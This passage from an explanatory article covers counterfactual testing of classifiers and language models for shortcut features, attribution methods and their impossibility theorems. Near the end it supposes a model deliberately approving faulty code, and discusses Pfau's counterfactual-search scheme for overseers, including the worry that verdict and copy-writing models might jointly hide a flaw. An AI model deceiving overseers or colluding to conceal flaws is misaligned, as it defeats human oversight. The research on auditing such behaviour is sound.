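where X is the property, F is the classifier's output and n is the number of pictures. A score of 0.01 means that the output moves by an average of one percentage point per step.

A series of edits can reveal effects that a single edit would miss. Suppose a program estimates age from photographs, and a young person's hair is changed from brown to grey to white. The estimate may rise with the grey hair and fall back with the white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only the first and last pictures would then show no effect. The score includes both the rise and the fall because it ignores the direction of change.

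To test the method, researchers trained three classifiers to tell cats from dogs. The first was trained on cats and dogs with fur of all shades, the second on only dark cats and light dogs, and the third on only light cats and dark dogs. The researchers then darkened either the fur or, for comparison, the background in a picture of a light-furred dog.

| Classifier | Score for fur | Output changed | Score for background | Output changed |
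|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shades | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

Fur had at least ten times as much influence as the background in every case, so the editing model's general effect on a picture can't explain the result. But the score on this one picture barely distinguishes the biased classifiers from the unbiased one, which also moved towards "cat" as the fur darkened. The changed outputs do distinguish them, because the second classifier switched from "dog" to "cat" and the third switched from the wrong answer to the right one. The scores differed more clearly across all the test pictures of dark cats, averaging 0.0015, 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the three classifiers.

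Penzel and Denzler also test whether each score could be due to noise, by comparing it with the scores from 10,000 random reorderings of the outputs. All six scores in the table passed, even the 0.00006 for background lighting, so passing shows that an effect is systematic but not that it is large enough to matter.

The same approach revealed a more dangerous shortcut in classifiers for skin lesions. In some medical collections, coloured patches appear in photographs of harmless moles but not in those of melanoma, a skin cancer. The researchers trained four kinds of network on data with this pattern and on data without any patches. They then blended patches, at increasing opacity, into ten melanoma pictures that a network had classified correctly. For the ResNet-18, the score was 0.00531 after training with patches and 0.00061 after training without them. As the patches became more visible,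 the average output of the ResNet-18 trained with patches changed from melanoma to harmless mole, which was an error because the lesions were still melanomas.

In another test, the researchers placed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and photographed them from all sides. This changed only the viewing angle, without any digital editing. CLIP was best at matching the toys with their correct descriptions when they were photographed from the side, and worst when they were photographed from the front or back.

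They also compared how well their score and six attribution methods identified which edits had changed a classifier's output. For the two classifiers with biased fur colours, the score was right for 82% to 84% of the edits, against 57% to 68% for the attributions. For the skin-lesion networks, it was right for 93% to 96%, against 73% to 80%. These results are a weak argument for preferring the score, because the score already uses the classifier's outputs on the edited pictures, and comparing the first output with the last would identify every change. The experiment also measured how much each attribution map changed after an edit, whereas a tester uses the original map to choose the edit.

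The method requires a person to name the property first, perhaps with help from an attribution. The result applies only to the model version tested. When the researchers trained networks to recognise young faces, the influence of grey hair on their output for one young person's picture rose and fell sharply between training rounds. The two networks they examined most closely classified the unedited picture correctly after every round, so ordinary testing on it would have shown no change.

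### Finding and fixing shortcuts on a small budget

Delzer and Bender tested whether other people could find and fix shortcuts with these tools. They trained image classifiers for nine cases, using two versions each of four datasets and one version of a fifth. In the eight constructed cases, each classifier had only 1,000 pictures for training and tuning, and the shortcut gave the wrong answer for 1% or 2% of them. In one case, smiling faces usually had a bold watermark in the corner and other faces a faint one. One classifier trained on these faces correctly classified 94% of the tuning pictures, but only 51.3% of a balanced test set and 7.3% of the pictures with the worst combination of expression and watermark.

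SpRAy worked reliably only for the simplest shortcut, the brightness of a plain background. It gave usable results in five of the nine cases, and some of those were poor. In one version of the watermark data, it assigned 30 pictures to the rare group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only 20% of those pictures belonged there. The original source tag was easier to detect because it was either present or absent, while every face in this data had a watermark of some strength.

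Automatic grouping almost never matched the true groups, so the researchers usually drew the group boundaries by hand. They knew which shortcut to look for, but a tester normally would not. Sometimes the maps formed groups around another feature, such as a black bar across some tissue images.

They then compared five ways of correcting the classifiers. The first four require labels showing which pictures contain the shortcut, and the main comparison used the true labels. The last column averages the nine cases, giving equal weight to each combination of right answer and shortcut.

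| Method | How it corrects the classifier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | Retrains with more weight on groups with high error | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | Removes activity associated with the shortcut | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for sensitivity to the shortcut | 78.9% |
| CFKD | Retrains on counterfactual failures | 84.1% |

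Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) retrains a classifier on the same kind of failure that a tester looks for. An algorithm alters each picture until the classifier changes its output, and a teacher then judges whether the right answer has also changed. If it hasn't, the altered picture shows oversensitivity, and CFKD adds it to the training data with the original label. For instance, if the algorithm made a watermark bolder and left an unsmiling mouth alone, retraining on that picture would teach the classifier not to treat the watermark as a sign of a smile.

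CFKD performed best in six of the nine cases. However, the teacher was another network the researchers had trained on balanced data, and it judged four altered copies of every picture. A human expert would have had to make about 4,000 judgments for most of the datasets. CFKD also failed on one set of tissue images, where average accuracy did not change and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Each case used a single starting classifier, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

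### From images to text

In text, a background feature may be a habit of the people who wrote the training examples. Many text classifiers learn to judge how one sentence, the premise, relates to a second, the hypothesis. The premise may support the hypothesis (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). People asked to write contradictions often use words such as "not" and "never", so a classifier can learn that a negation in the hypothesis means "contradiction", even though many hypotheses with a negation agree with the premise.

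In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) present an automated procedure that finds such cues and tests whether a classifier relies on them. They apply it to versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs.

In the first stage, GPT-4o received 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposed cues, which are surface patterns that should not be needed for the task. It wrote each cue as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. This produced 625 candidates, and 172 remained after the procedure merged duplicates and removed faulty code.

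The second stage checks whether a cue is associated with a label in the data. For example, 53% of the pairs with a negation in the hypothesis were contradictions, compared with about 28% of the others. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an association at least this strong if cue and label were unrelated. The procedure corrects for the number of tests and repeats each significant one on held-out data. It then ranks the remaining cues by strength of association, frequency and predictive accuracy, and keeps the top ten.

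An association in the data doesn't show that a classifier uses it. The third stage therefore looks at pairs where the cue is present but points to the wrong label, such as entailments with a negation in the hypothesis. If the classifier relies on negation, it should output "contradiction" too often for these pairs. The procedure compares this rate, p₁, with the rate on pairs without the cue, p₀, using a two-proportion test:

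z = (p₁ − p₀) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of pairs and p is the rate in both groups together. Suppose a classifier wrongly outputs "contradiction" for 12% of 1,000 pairs with a negation and 5% of 4,000 comparable pairs without one. Then z is about 8.1, far above the 2.33 needed for significance at the 1% level. All ten cues passed this stage for both classifiers. But pairs with a negation may also resemble contradictions in other ways, so the procedure still has to edit the cue itself.

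In the fourth stage, GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the cue while keeping the right answer. The code for the cue checks whether the cue is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels each new pair without seeing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o receives feedback and tries again.

In one example, about temples in Nepal, the original hypothesis was that no one knows how to build in the pagoda style, and the new one is that the style is unknown and that temples "cannot" use it. The pair is still a contradiction, but the new hypothesis still contains a negation. "Cannot" passed the check only because the code's word list includes "can't" and "not" but omits "cannot".

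The final stage measures the change in the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue:

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair).

It counts a cue as verified if the average probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. Nine of the ten cues passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. For each model, the same cues passed in all three training runs. The table shows five of the ten cues. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the cue.

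| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average drop, BERT | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 points | BERT only |
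| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava are right that a strong association in the data need not affect the classifier, but the last row, which they cite as evidence, is inconclusive. BERT's average drop was nearly as large as for negation, which passed. The main difference is that this test had only 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test of that size had only a 34% chance of detecting the effect.

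The verified effects also need some caution because some edits may have changed the correct label. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 edited sentence pairs had kept their label. If one edit in ten changes the correct label, even a perfect classifier would give the original label a lower probability for those pairs, which could lower the average by up to 10 points. The other five pairs were borderline, so the true contribution is probably smaller. For three of the cues, RoBERTa's response to the same edits was too small to count, which suggests that faulty edits do not explain BERT's drop on those cues.

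The procedure has no matched control edits. Rewriting an entailment so that the two sentences share at most two words may make it harder to understand, which could itself lower the model's confidence. Many of the edits also removed several cues at once, so the drop in confidence is an upper limit on any single cue's influence.

These drops measure reliance. Evidence of actual failures comes from HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead classifiers that rely on shared words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", although the words are the same. BERT correctly classified only 9.5% of the non-entailed HANS pairs of this general kind, compared with 80.5% for RoBERTa. Verification had shown that both classifiers relied on shared words, but that result alone would not have predicted such a large difference in failures. Retraining BERT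 with the verified cues raised its accuracy on all of HANS from 52.4% to as much as 65.0%.

The researchers also applied the procedure to classifying comments as toxic or harmless, and all ten selected cues passed for both classifiers. Removing terms for religious groups, along with any other cues in the same comment, lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 43 points. This is a serious fault, because mentioning a religion should not make a comment toxic. Removing insults such as "idiot" caused the largest drop, about 67 points. Insults are a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide which of the verified cues are background features.

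Film reviews provided a partial check against false alarms. The procedure selected opinion words such as "superb" and "terrible", but when GPT-4o removed them and kept the opinion, BERT's probabilities hardly changed. None of the 13 cues with enough examples passed the test for reliance. Rewriting a text therefore does not always lower the classifier's confidence. The check is partial because a long review contains many other clues to the label, unlike a pair of short sentences.

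UNMASK uses no attributions, and it proposes cues without input from the classifier. It can therefore miss a cue that the classifier uses but GPT-4o does not propose, as well as any feature that is hard to express in a line of code, such as topic or writing style. Attributions could supply more candidates for the later stages to test.

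## What a failed test shows without reading the model's reasoning

Apart from any attribution that suggests what to edit, a test for a background feature uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A tester can therefore show that a classifier relies on snow without tracing the computation inside it. If a language model writes out its reasoning, the tester doesn't have to read that reasoning or trust it. The argument from a changed output to reliance has three premises:

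1. The edit changed only the background feature.
2. That feature does not affect the right answer.
3. The output changed by more than noise and control edits can explain.

If the edit changed only the intended feature, and the output changed more than noise or control edits can explain, the output depends on that feature for this input, whether or not it should. If the edit did not change the correct answer and the two outputs conflict, at least one of them is wrong, whatever caused the change. A test can therefore show an error without showing reliance on the feature, or the reverse.

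### When nobody knows the right answer

The tester usually knows the right answer and can see which output is wrong. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) apply the same argument to cases where nobody can check an answer on its own. They look for inputs whose right answers must be related in a known way, even if the answers themselves are unknown. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing.

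Their clearest results come from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win, so the board's orientation is a background feature. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's evaluations, which range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, under several rotations and reflections. The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Random variation can't explain these differences, because the researchers ran Leela in a deterministic mode.

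In each of those 180 cases, at least one evaluation must be badly wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules that hold without exception, so every violation is a real error, but they miss errors that no such rule covers.

### Edits that change two things at once

Replacing "he" with "she" in a patient's history changes both the patient's gender and the wording, and a language model may react to any change in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* (2026) that every edit to a text has this problem. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed its answer to 14.1%, or about seven fewer questions.

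The gender swap therefore isn't evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. It still reveals errors, because when gender doesn't affect the diagnosis, at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong, whether the gender or the wording caused the conflict.

The size of the control paraphrase matters too. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when it altered 60%. Yang and colleagues used matched paraphrases to re-examine an earlier study, which had reported that gender and writing style in 100 patient descriptions affected language models' answers. Only 5 of their 120 comparisons were significant, all from the smaller of two models after the researchers added expressive language such as "really" and exclamation marks.

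A test with matched controls can still detect a strong effect. When the researchers asked the smaller model whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of its answers. But a paraphrase can slightly alter the meaning of a medical text, which makes it too strict a control, and 100 descriptions is a small sample. Where the tests found no difference, the result is therefore only weak evidence that gender had no effect.

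Controls for pictures need the same care. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tested whether classifiers relied on suspected cues by comparing the effect of each edit with the effect of minor pixel changes. The test also wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. After seeing these false alarms, Alavi changed the control to a placebo of the same kind as the main edit, and the test then confirmed none of the 30.

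Another safeguard is to make the same change in several ways. If the model labels a wolf "husky" on grass, sand and tarmac, but still labels it "wolf" on other patches of snow, an oddity in one replacement picture is unlikely to have caused the errors.

### Background that is real evidence

Grass really does make a cow more likely. Suppose a blurred shape fits a camel twice as well as a cow. In pictures with grass, cows are four times as common as camels, and in pictures with sand they are a quarter as common. The odds that the shape is a cow are then

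4 × ½ = 2 on grass, and ¼ × ½ = ⅛ on sand.

The best guess is "cow" on grass and "camel" on sand. If a tester moves the same animal between grass and sand, one of these guesses must be wrong. But nobody could have made a better guess from the picture, so the error doesn't show a fault in the model.

If a sharp picture fits a cow 1,000 times as well as a camel, the odds in favor of a cow are 4,000 to 1 on grass and 250 to 1 on sand, so a sound classifier would answer "cow" both times. The test is most informative when the object is clear enough to settle the answer by itself.

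Alavi's experiments show how much background cues can contribute to a classifier's accuracy. They used small pictures of cats and dogs with four planted cues, such as a coloured border, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. A classifier trained on these pictures scored 99.2% on new pictures of the same kind, although the animals alone were enough for only about 73% accuracy. Relying on the cues worked well as long as they matched the labels, but accuracy was 0% on the worst combination of misleading cues.

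*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A feature is informative if it helps to predict the right answer in the data. The right answer is invariant to a feature if changing the feature wouldn't change the answer. For example, grass helps to predict that an image shows a cow, but removing the grass doesn't change the right answer. According to the paper, this combination is especially troubling because such correlations often fail in new settings.

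*Spawrious* (2023) points out that people use context too. It counts a cue as harmful when the cue can trigger the answer without the object present, as grass did for the toy cow classifier.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that in language, the right answer often depends on a feature that researchers call spurious. For example, deleting "not" from a sentence usually changes what the sentence contradicts, so a model that kept its answer would be wrong. The tester therefore has to reword the sentence instead, as UNMASK does.

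Some edits will change the right answer despite these precautions, but a tester can allow for them by having people check a sample. Let c be the share of edited copies on which the output changed, and δ the share of edits that changed the right answer. Even if the output changed on every faulty copy, the share of sound copies on which it changed is at least

(c − δ) / (1 − δ).

If c is 12% and δ is 5%, this comes to 7.4%. Alavi uses the corresponding upper limit, c / (1 − δ), which is 12.6% here. The estimate of δ is uncertain. For background and watermark edits, checks of 50 copies were consistent with a true δ of up to 5.8%.

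### Random variation

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an output can change even when the input doesn't. Suppose a model approves a loan application 80% of the time, with or without the applicant's photograph. If a tester runs each version once, there is a 32% chance that the two decisions will differ (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore uses a permutation test to compare many outputs from each version. For the loan application, a tester could run each version ten times, pool the 20 outputs and split them randomly into two groups of ten. Repeating the split thousands of times shows how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the one observed. If the model approved nine times with the photograph and twice without it, chance would produce such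 a gap only about 0.5% of the time. With eight approvals against three, it would do so about 7% of the time, which is too often for most testers to rule out chance.

Free-text outputs rarely match word for word, so Rauba and colleagues score how similar each pair is in meaning. They then test whether outputs from different versions are less similar than outputs from the same version.

Running the same prompt repeatedly measures sampling noise, but not how much the answers vary after a harmless change such as a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues measured both on the patient descriptions. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than sampling noise. In 12 of those 14, the effect was no longer significant when compared with that of a matched paraphrase.

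### Why an unchanged output does not prove independence

An edit can leave the output unchanged because the edited feature doesn't matter, or because something else in the input has the same effect. Suppose horse photographs carry two watermarks, one in the corner and one in the centre. Two classifiers have learned to use them. Each feature below is 1 if present and 0 if absent.

Adding classifier: logit = horse + 3 × corner + 3 × centre − 3.5

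Either-mark classifier: logit = horse + 6 × max(corner, centre) − 3.5

The table gives the probability of "horse" for each copy.

| Copy | Adding classifier | Either-mark classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Horse with both marks | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Corner mark removed | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Centre mark removed | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Both marks removed | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Empty field, no marks | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Empty field, corner mark added | 0.38 | 0.92 |

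Both classifiers fail to recognise the horse when both watermarks are removed, but still output "horse" when only one is. A tester who removes one mark at a time may therefore wrongly conclude that neither classifier uses them. Checking the probabilities would reveal that the adding classifier does, because its probability drops to 0.62 when one mark is removed. The either-mark classifier's probability doesn't change until both are gone.

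*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses the same problem for researchers who switch off parts of a network. It compares the problem to two rocks hitting a bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would have shattered it.

One remedy is to change features in combination. Testing all 255 combinations of eight suspected cues is feasible for one picture but not for thousands. Another method takes fewer tests: remove the cue with the largest effect, leave it out and test the others again. This doesn't work if no single cue has an effect. Mueller also recommends adding a feature where it was absent. In the example, adding the corner mark to an empty field immediately reveals the either-mark classifier.

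Alavi observed similar effects in trained networks. One experiment used photographs of birds with two cues, the background and a watermark. The classifier got 2.7% of the pictures wrong when only the watermark was misleading and 8.1% when only the background was. When both were misleading, it got 33.5% wrong, about three times the sum of the separate figures. When only one cue was misleading, the other had partly compensated for it. One run of an automated search for cues found the watermark only after Alavi had retrained the classifier to ignore the background.

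In three of five training runs, a test that counted changed answers found none of the eight cues planted in the cat and dog pictures. Measuring the change in the logit instead revealed all eight. Complete redundancy, as in the either-mark classifier, may be rarer. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated it in large language models, and that when an effect has several causes, each usually adds something measurable. A tester who can see probabilities should therefore record them as well as the answers.

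Averages can hide reliance too. If an edit turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same. For this reason, *Say It Another Way* (2025) warns that a model may still be sensitive to paraphrasing even when there is no consistent shift in correctness.

An effect can also be consistent but too small to change many answers. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping a biography's gender from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, as earlier research on gender stereotypes would predict. But gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

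### Dependence, mechanism and motive

When all three premises hold, a changed output shows that the model depends on the feature for this input and this kind of edit. It doesn't show how the dependence works or why the model has it. Suppose a language model approves faulty code that contains the comment "checked by the security team", and rejects the same code without the comment. The model may have learned that such comments tend to accompany good code, it may give weight to any claim of authority, or it may be deliberately approving bad code and using the comment as an excuse. All three explanations predict the same two outputs, and the approval is wrong under each.

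More edits can narrow the possible explanations. If "checked by the catering team" has the same effect, the security team's authority isn't what matters. But a single pair of outputs can't reveal a motive. Similarly, a 2026 Anthropic evaluation of interpretability tools scores predictions about whether an edit will change a model's behaviour, and does not treat open-ended explanations of the causes as ground truth.

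Seeing part of a model's mechanism also doesn't establish that the output depends on a particular feature of the input. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a network's grass detector may depend on the grass, and the network's output may depend on the detector, without the output depending on the grass.

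### A proposal for flaws that an overseer would miss

All these tests require someone to know which feature to change. In *Auditing LMs with counterfactual search*, Jacob Pfau (2024) considers cases where nobody does. A model judges a plan, program or argument with a subtle flaw that it can detect but the person or weaker model overseeing it can't. Asking the model for criticisms may not help, because it has learned what criticism looks like from human reviewers, who would also have missed the flaw.

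His main example is a research paper claiming that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can't plan certain tasks without writing out intermediate steps. In the paper's code, a small transformer fails at such a task. The overseer asks a model whether the paper is trustworthy, and the model answers yes. But the small transformer fails only because of the code's positional encoding, the way it represents the order of the tokens, and would succeed with a better one.

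Pfau wants to find a copy of the paper and code in which only the positional encoding is different, and put the same question to the model. It then has two options:

- It can call the edited paper untrustworthy. This conflicts with its first answer, because the paper's claim about transformers is the same in both versions.
- It can call the edited paper trustworthy. The overseer then runs the edited code, which completes the task and proves the model wrong.

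The dilemma works only if the overseer asks about the claim. If the overseer instead asks whether the code supports the paper, the model can correctly answer yes for the original and no for the edited copy. The second option also requires something the overseer can check, such as code that runs, and many plans and arguments include nothing like that.

To find such a copy, Pfau proposes searching for the edited input x′ that maximises

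log P(y′|x′) + log P(x′|x) − log P(x′),

where x is the original input, y′ is the opposite verdict and P is the probability that a language model assigns.

- log P(y′|x′) is high when the edited copy makes the opposite verdict likely.
- log P(x′|x) is high when the copy is easy to predict for a model that has just read the original.
- Subtracting log P(x′) removes credit for text that would be easy to predict anyway.

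The last two terms together measure how much the original helps the model predict the copy. Pfau uses the negative of this quantity as the distance. A Spanish translation of x counts as close, although it shares few words with x, because a model given x can predict most of the translation.

The measure can also reflect patterns that no person has noticed. Pfau imagines a faulty random number generator whose coin flips alternate slightly too often. If a model has learned this pattern from its training data, it will treat an edited string of flips that fits the pattern as closer to the original than an arbitrary edit of the same size.

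The invented figures below show how the terms combine.

| Edited copy | log P(y′\|x′) | log P(x′\|x) | log P(x′) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | −4.6 | −2 | −900 | 893.4 |
| New positional encoding | −0.1 | −30 | −905 | 874.9 |
| A different flawed paper | −0.1 | −895 | −900 | 4.9 |

The objective easily rules out the different paper, because reading the original barely helps to predict it. But the identical copy has the highest total, even though the probability of the opposite verdict on it is only 1%. The terms for a long text can run to hundreds, so they far outweigh the term for the verdict. The search therefore has to either exclude copies that don't change the verdict, as Pfau suggests, or give the verdict more weight.

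In the full scheme, a second model learns to write high-scoring copies. A trusted, weaker model then compares the two inputs and the two verdicts, and decides whether to accept the original verdict.

Pfau also describes several ways the search could go wrong. It might find meaningless changes that happen to score well, or changes whose effect the overseer already understands, such as swapping a safe software library for one with known security flaws. It might also change several things at once, which would make it hard for the overseer to tell which change mattered. For example, a later version of the paper would probably have a better positional encoding along with other updates, so a copy with all of these changes could be easier to predict than one with only the new encoding.

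### The trial and the objections

Pfau tried the objective on a question of authorship. He took a passage about AI by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and had GPT-4 rewrite it 25 times in the style of Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI. Llama-2-13b scored the rewrites. He compared the rewrite most likely to pass as Yudkowsky's with one that scored well on the full objective.

The first was over 50% longer than the original, while the second stayed closer to it and still had a 99% probability of counting as Yudkowsky's. Pfau felt he had learned something about Yudkowsky's style, which he didn't know well. He calls the interpretation highly subjective and doesn't consider the results strong evidence for the measure.

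The trial shows that the terms can pick out a closer rewrite from a small set. It does not test the main claim, because Pfau chose the type of edit in advance and there was no hidden flaw to find.

A commenter objected that the best way to fix a flawed experiment may be something a human author would be unlikely to write. P(x′|x) would then be tiny, and the search would miss the copies that matter most. Pfau replied that a copy can score well even if its first few tokens are very unlikely, as long as the rest becomes predictable once the pattern is clear. He also hoped that a model trained on successful copies would learn to find others that random sampling would almost never produce.

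Another objection was that the score would not penalize nonsense. If the word "avocado" has a log-probability of −10 both with and without the original, the two terms cancel and inserting it does not lower the score. Pfau proposed subtracting only a fraction c of log P(x′). With c = 0.2, the stray word would lower the score by 8 points. He added that the overseer's check would also filter out gibberish.

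Commenters also suggested that the model giving verdicts and the model writing copies could both avoid revealing a flaw. Pfau agreed this was a risk, mainly if the two models train together, and was less worried if the model giving verdicts stays fixed. He also conceded that in one respect the search probably explores no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, because each finished copy yields only one verdict to learn from.

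The proposal uses the model's probabilities and doesn't need attributions, but it could use both. Pfau suggests using gradients to guide the search towards edits that strongly affect the verdict. For instance, the gradient of log P(y′|x′) could show which tokens to change, and the distance terms could then rank the resulting copies.

Pfau suggested, as a next step, building cases where a model is known to use a subtle feature, then checking whether edits to that feature score as closer than uninteresting edits. There seems to be no published test of this kind, so it is unclear whether an overseer can use the measure to find a flaw that nobody suspected.

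## When an attribution points to the wrong feature

An attribution can mislead a tester by giving a high score to a part of the input that has little effect on the output (a false lead) or a low score to a part that has a large effect (a missed feature).

Suppose a classifier outputs "wolf" for a photo of a wolf in snow because of a faint watermark in the corner, but the attribution gives the snow a high score and the watermark almost none. The tester replaces the snow with grass, and the output stays "wolf". This wastes only a few runs, but the tester never edits the watermark and so doesn't discover that the classifier relies on it.

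### Two models with the same score

Let f(x) = x and g(x) = min(2x, 1). The function g rises twice as fast as f until x reaches 0.5, and then stays at 1. The table compares them at the input x = 1, with a baseline of 0 for integrated gradients.

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients score | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at x = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output at x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at x = 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
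| Output at x = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

When a function has only one feature, completeness means that the feature's integrated gradients score equals the change in output between the baseline and the input, which is 1 for both f and g. Moving x from 1 to 0.9 lowers f by 0.1 but leaves g unchanged, so a tester who relied on the score would wrongly expect this edit to affect both functions equally.

The gradient differs between the two functions, so it is the better guide to the effect of a small edit. But it can still mislead about a large edit. In the earlier example of a function that levels off, the gradient of g is 0 at x = 1, yet g falls to 0.4 when x drops to 0.2.

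### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the first of these problems affects every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Completeness here also allows several baseline inputs, with the scores adding up to the difference between the model's output on the input being explained and its average output on the baselines. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, it gives each feature the score it would give if that feature's function were the whole model.

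Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP. SHAP adds the features one at a time, fills in the missing ones from other data, and averages each feature's effect over every possible order. Plain gradients and occlusion are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how a model behaves when one feature moves by up to δ from its present value. The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, for example that the output stays flat or that it rises. The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule to it, which may include a random choice. Specificity is the rule's probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its probability of correctly recognising the second, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

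specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule is guaranteed to beat guessing. The proof needs two assumptions:

- The feature can take any value in a range that extends beyond δ on both sides, and the baseline sometimes falls in the outer part of that range. A black image usually meets this condition, since black is far from the actual value of most pixels.
- The possible models include ones that combine either local behaviour with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

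One feature and one baseline input x′ are enough to show the idea behind the proof. A complete method must give the feature a score of F(x) − F(x′). Someone designing a model can choose its behaviour near x and its output at x′ separately, then join the two with straight lines. If the model is flat near x = 1, the feature scores 5 when the output at x′ is 5 lower than at x, and 0 when the two outputs are the same. Any score is therefore compatible with any local behaviour. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because one of the possible models depends on a single feature and ignores the rest.

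This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the scores are useless for the networks people train. In the 2018 tests on question answering, phrases made of high-scoring words caused far more failures than control phrases, so integrated gradients carried information about those models.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They moved individual features by up to 10% of their range and tested how well the attributions predicted which direction would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, no method did noticeably better than guessing.

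The image result is less discouraging for a tester than the tabular results. Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas a tester replaces a whole tag or background. A method could rank single pixels poorly and still pick out the right region. In tabular data, a single feature is a column such as income, which is what a tester would edit.

### Gradients have no guarantee either

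Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient does reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change. The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance how small is small enough. Consider

h(x) = x − 0.001 sin(1000(x − 1)).

This function never differs from f(x) = x by more than 0.001. But its tiny ripple makes the gradient 1 − cos(0) = 0 at x = 1, so a gradient map would show x as irrelevant there. Moving x from 1 to 0.9 still lowers the output by about 0.1, just as it does for f.

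Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalize this kind of example in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the model's prediction alone would allow. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even if its slope has a known limit. They become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change, which excludes ripples like the one in h. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees of limited depth.

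Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because a sufficiently flexible model can match any finite number of them and still behave in any way on the remaining inputs. Similarly, a counterfactual input that flips the output establishes the output only at that point, not at its neighbours. A proof that it is the closest such input would rule out flips at any closer input, but practical searches can't provide one.

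This standard requires certainty, so an explanation can fail it and still make some behaviours much more likely than others. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future work and consider only tabular data. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful in debugging, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. This applies to a tester who reruns the model.

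### After the model has been rerun

These theorems limit what anyone can conclude from an attribution alone, but they give no reason to doubt a failure that a tester found by running the model on an edited input.

The theorems mean that, without further knowledge of the model, a tester has no guarantee that the high-scoring parts are better places to look than randomly chosen ones. Evidence that they are better has to come from experiments, such as the comparisons of guided and random word choice. A low score also doesn't justify leaving a part untested.

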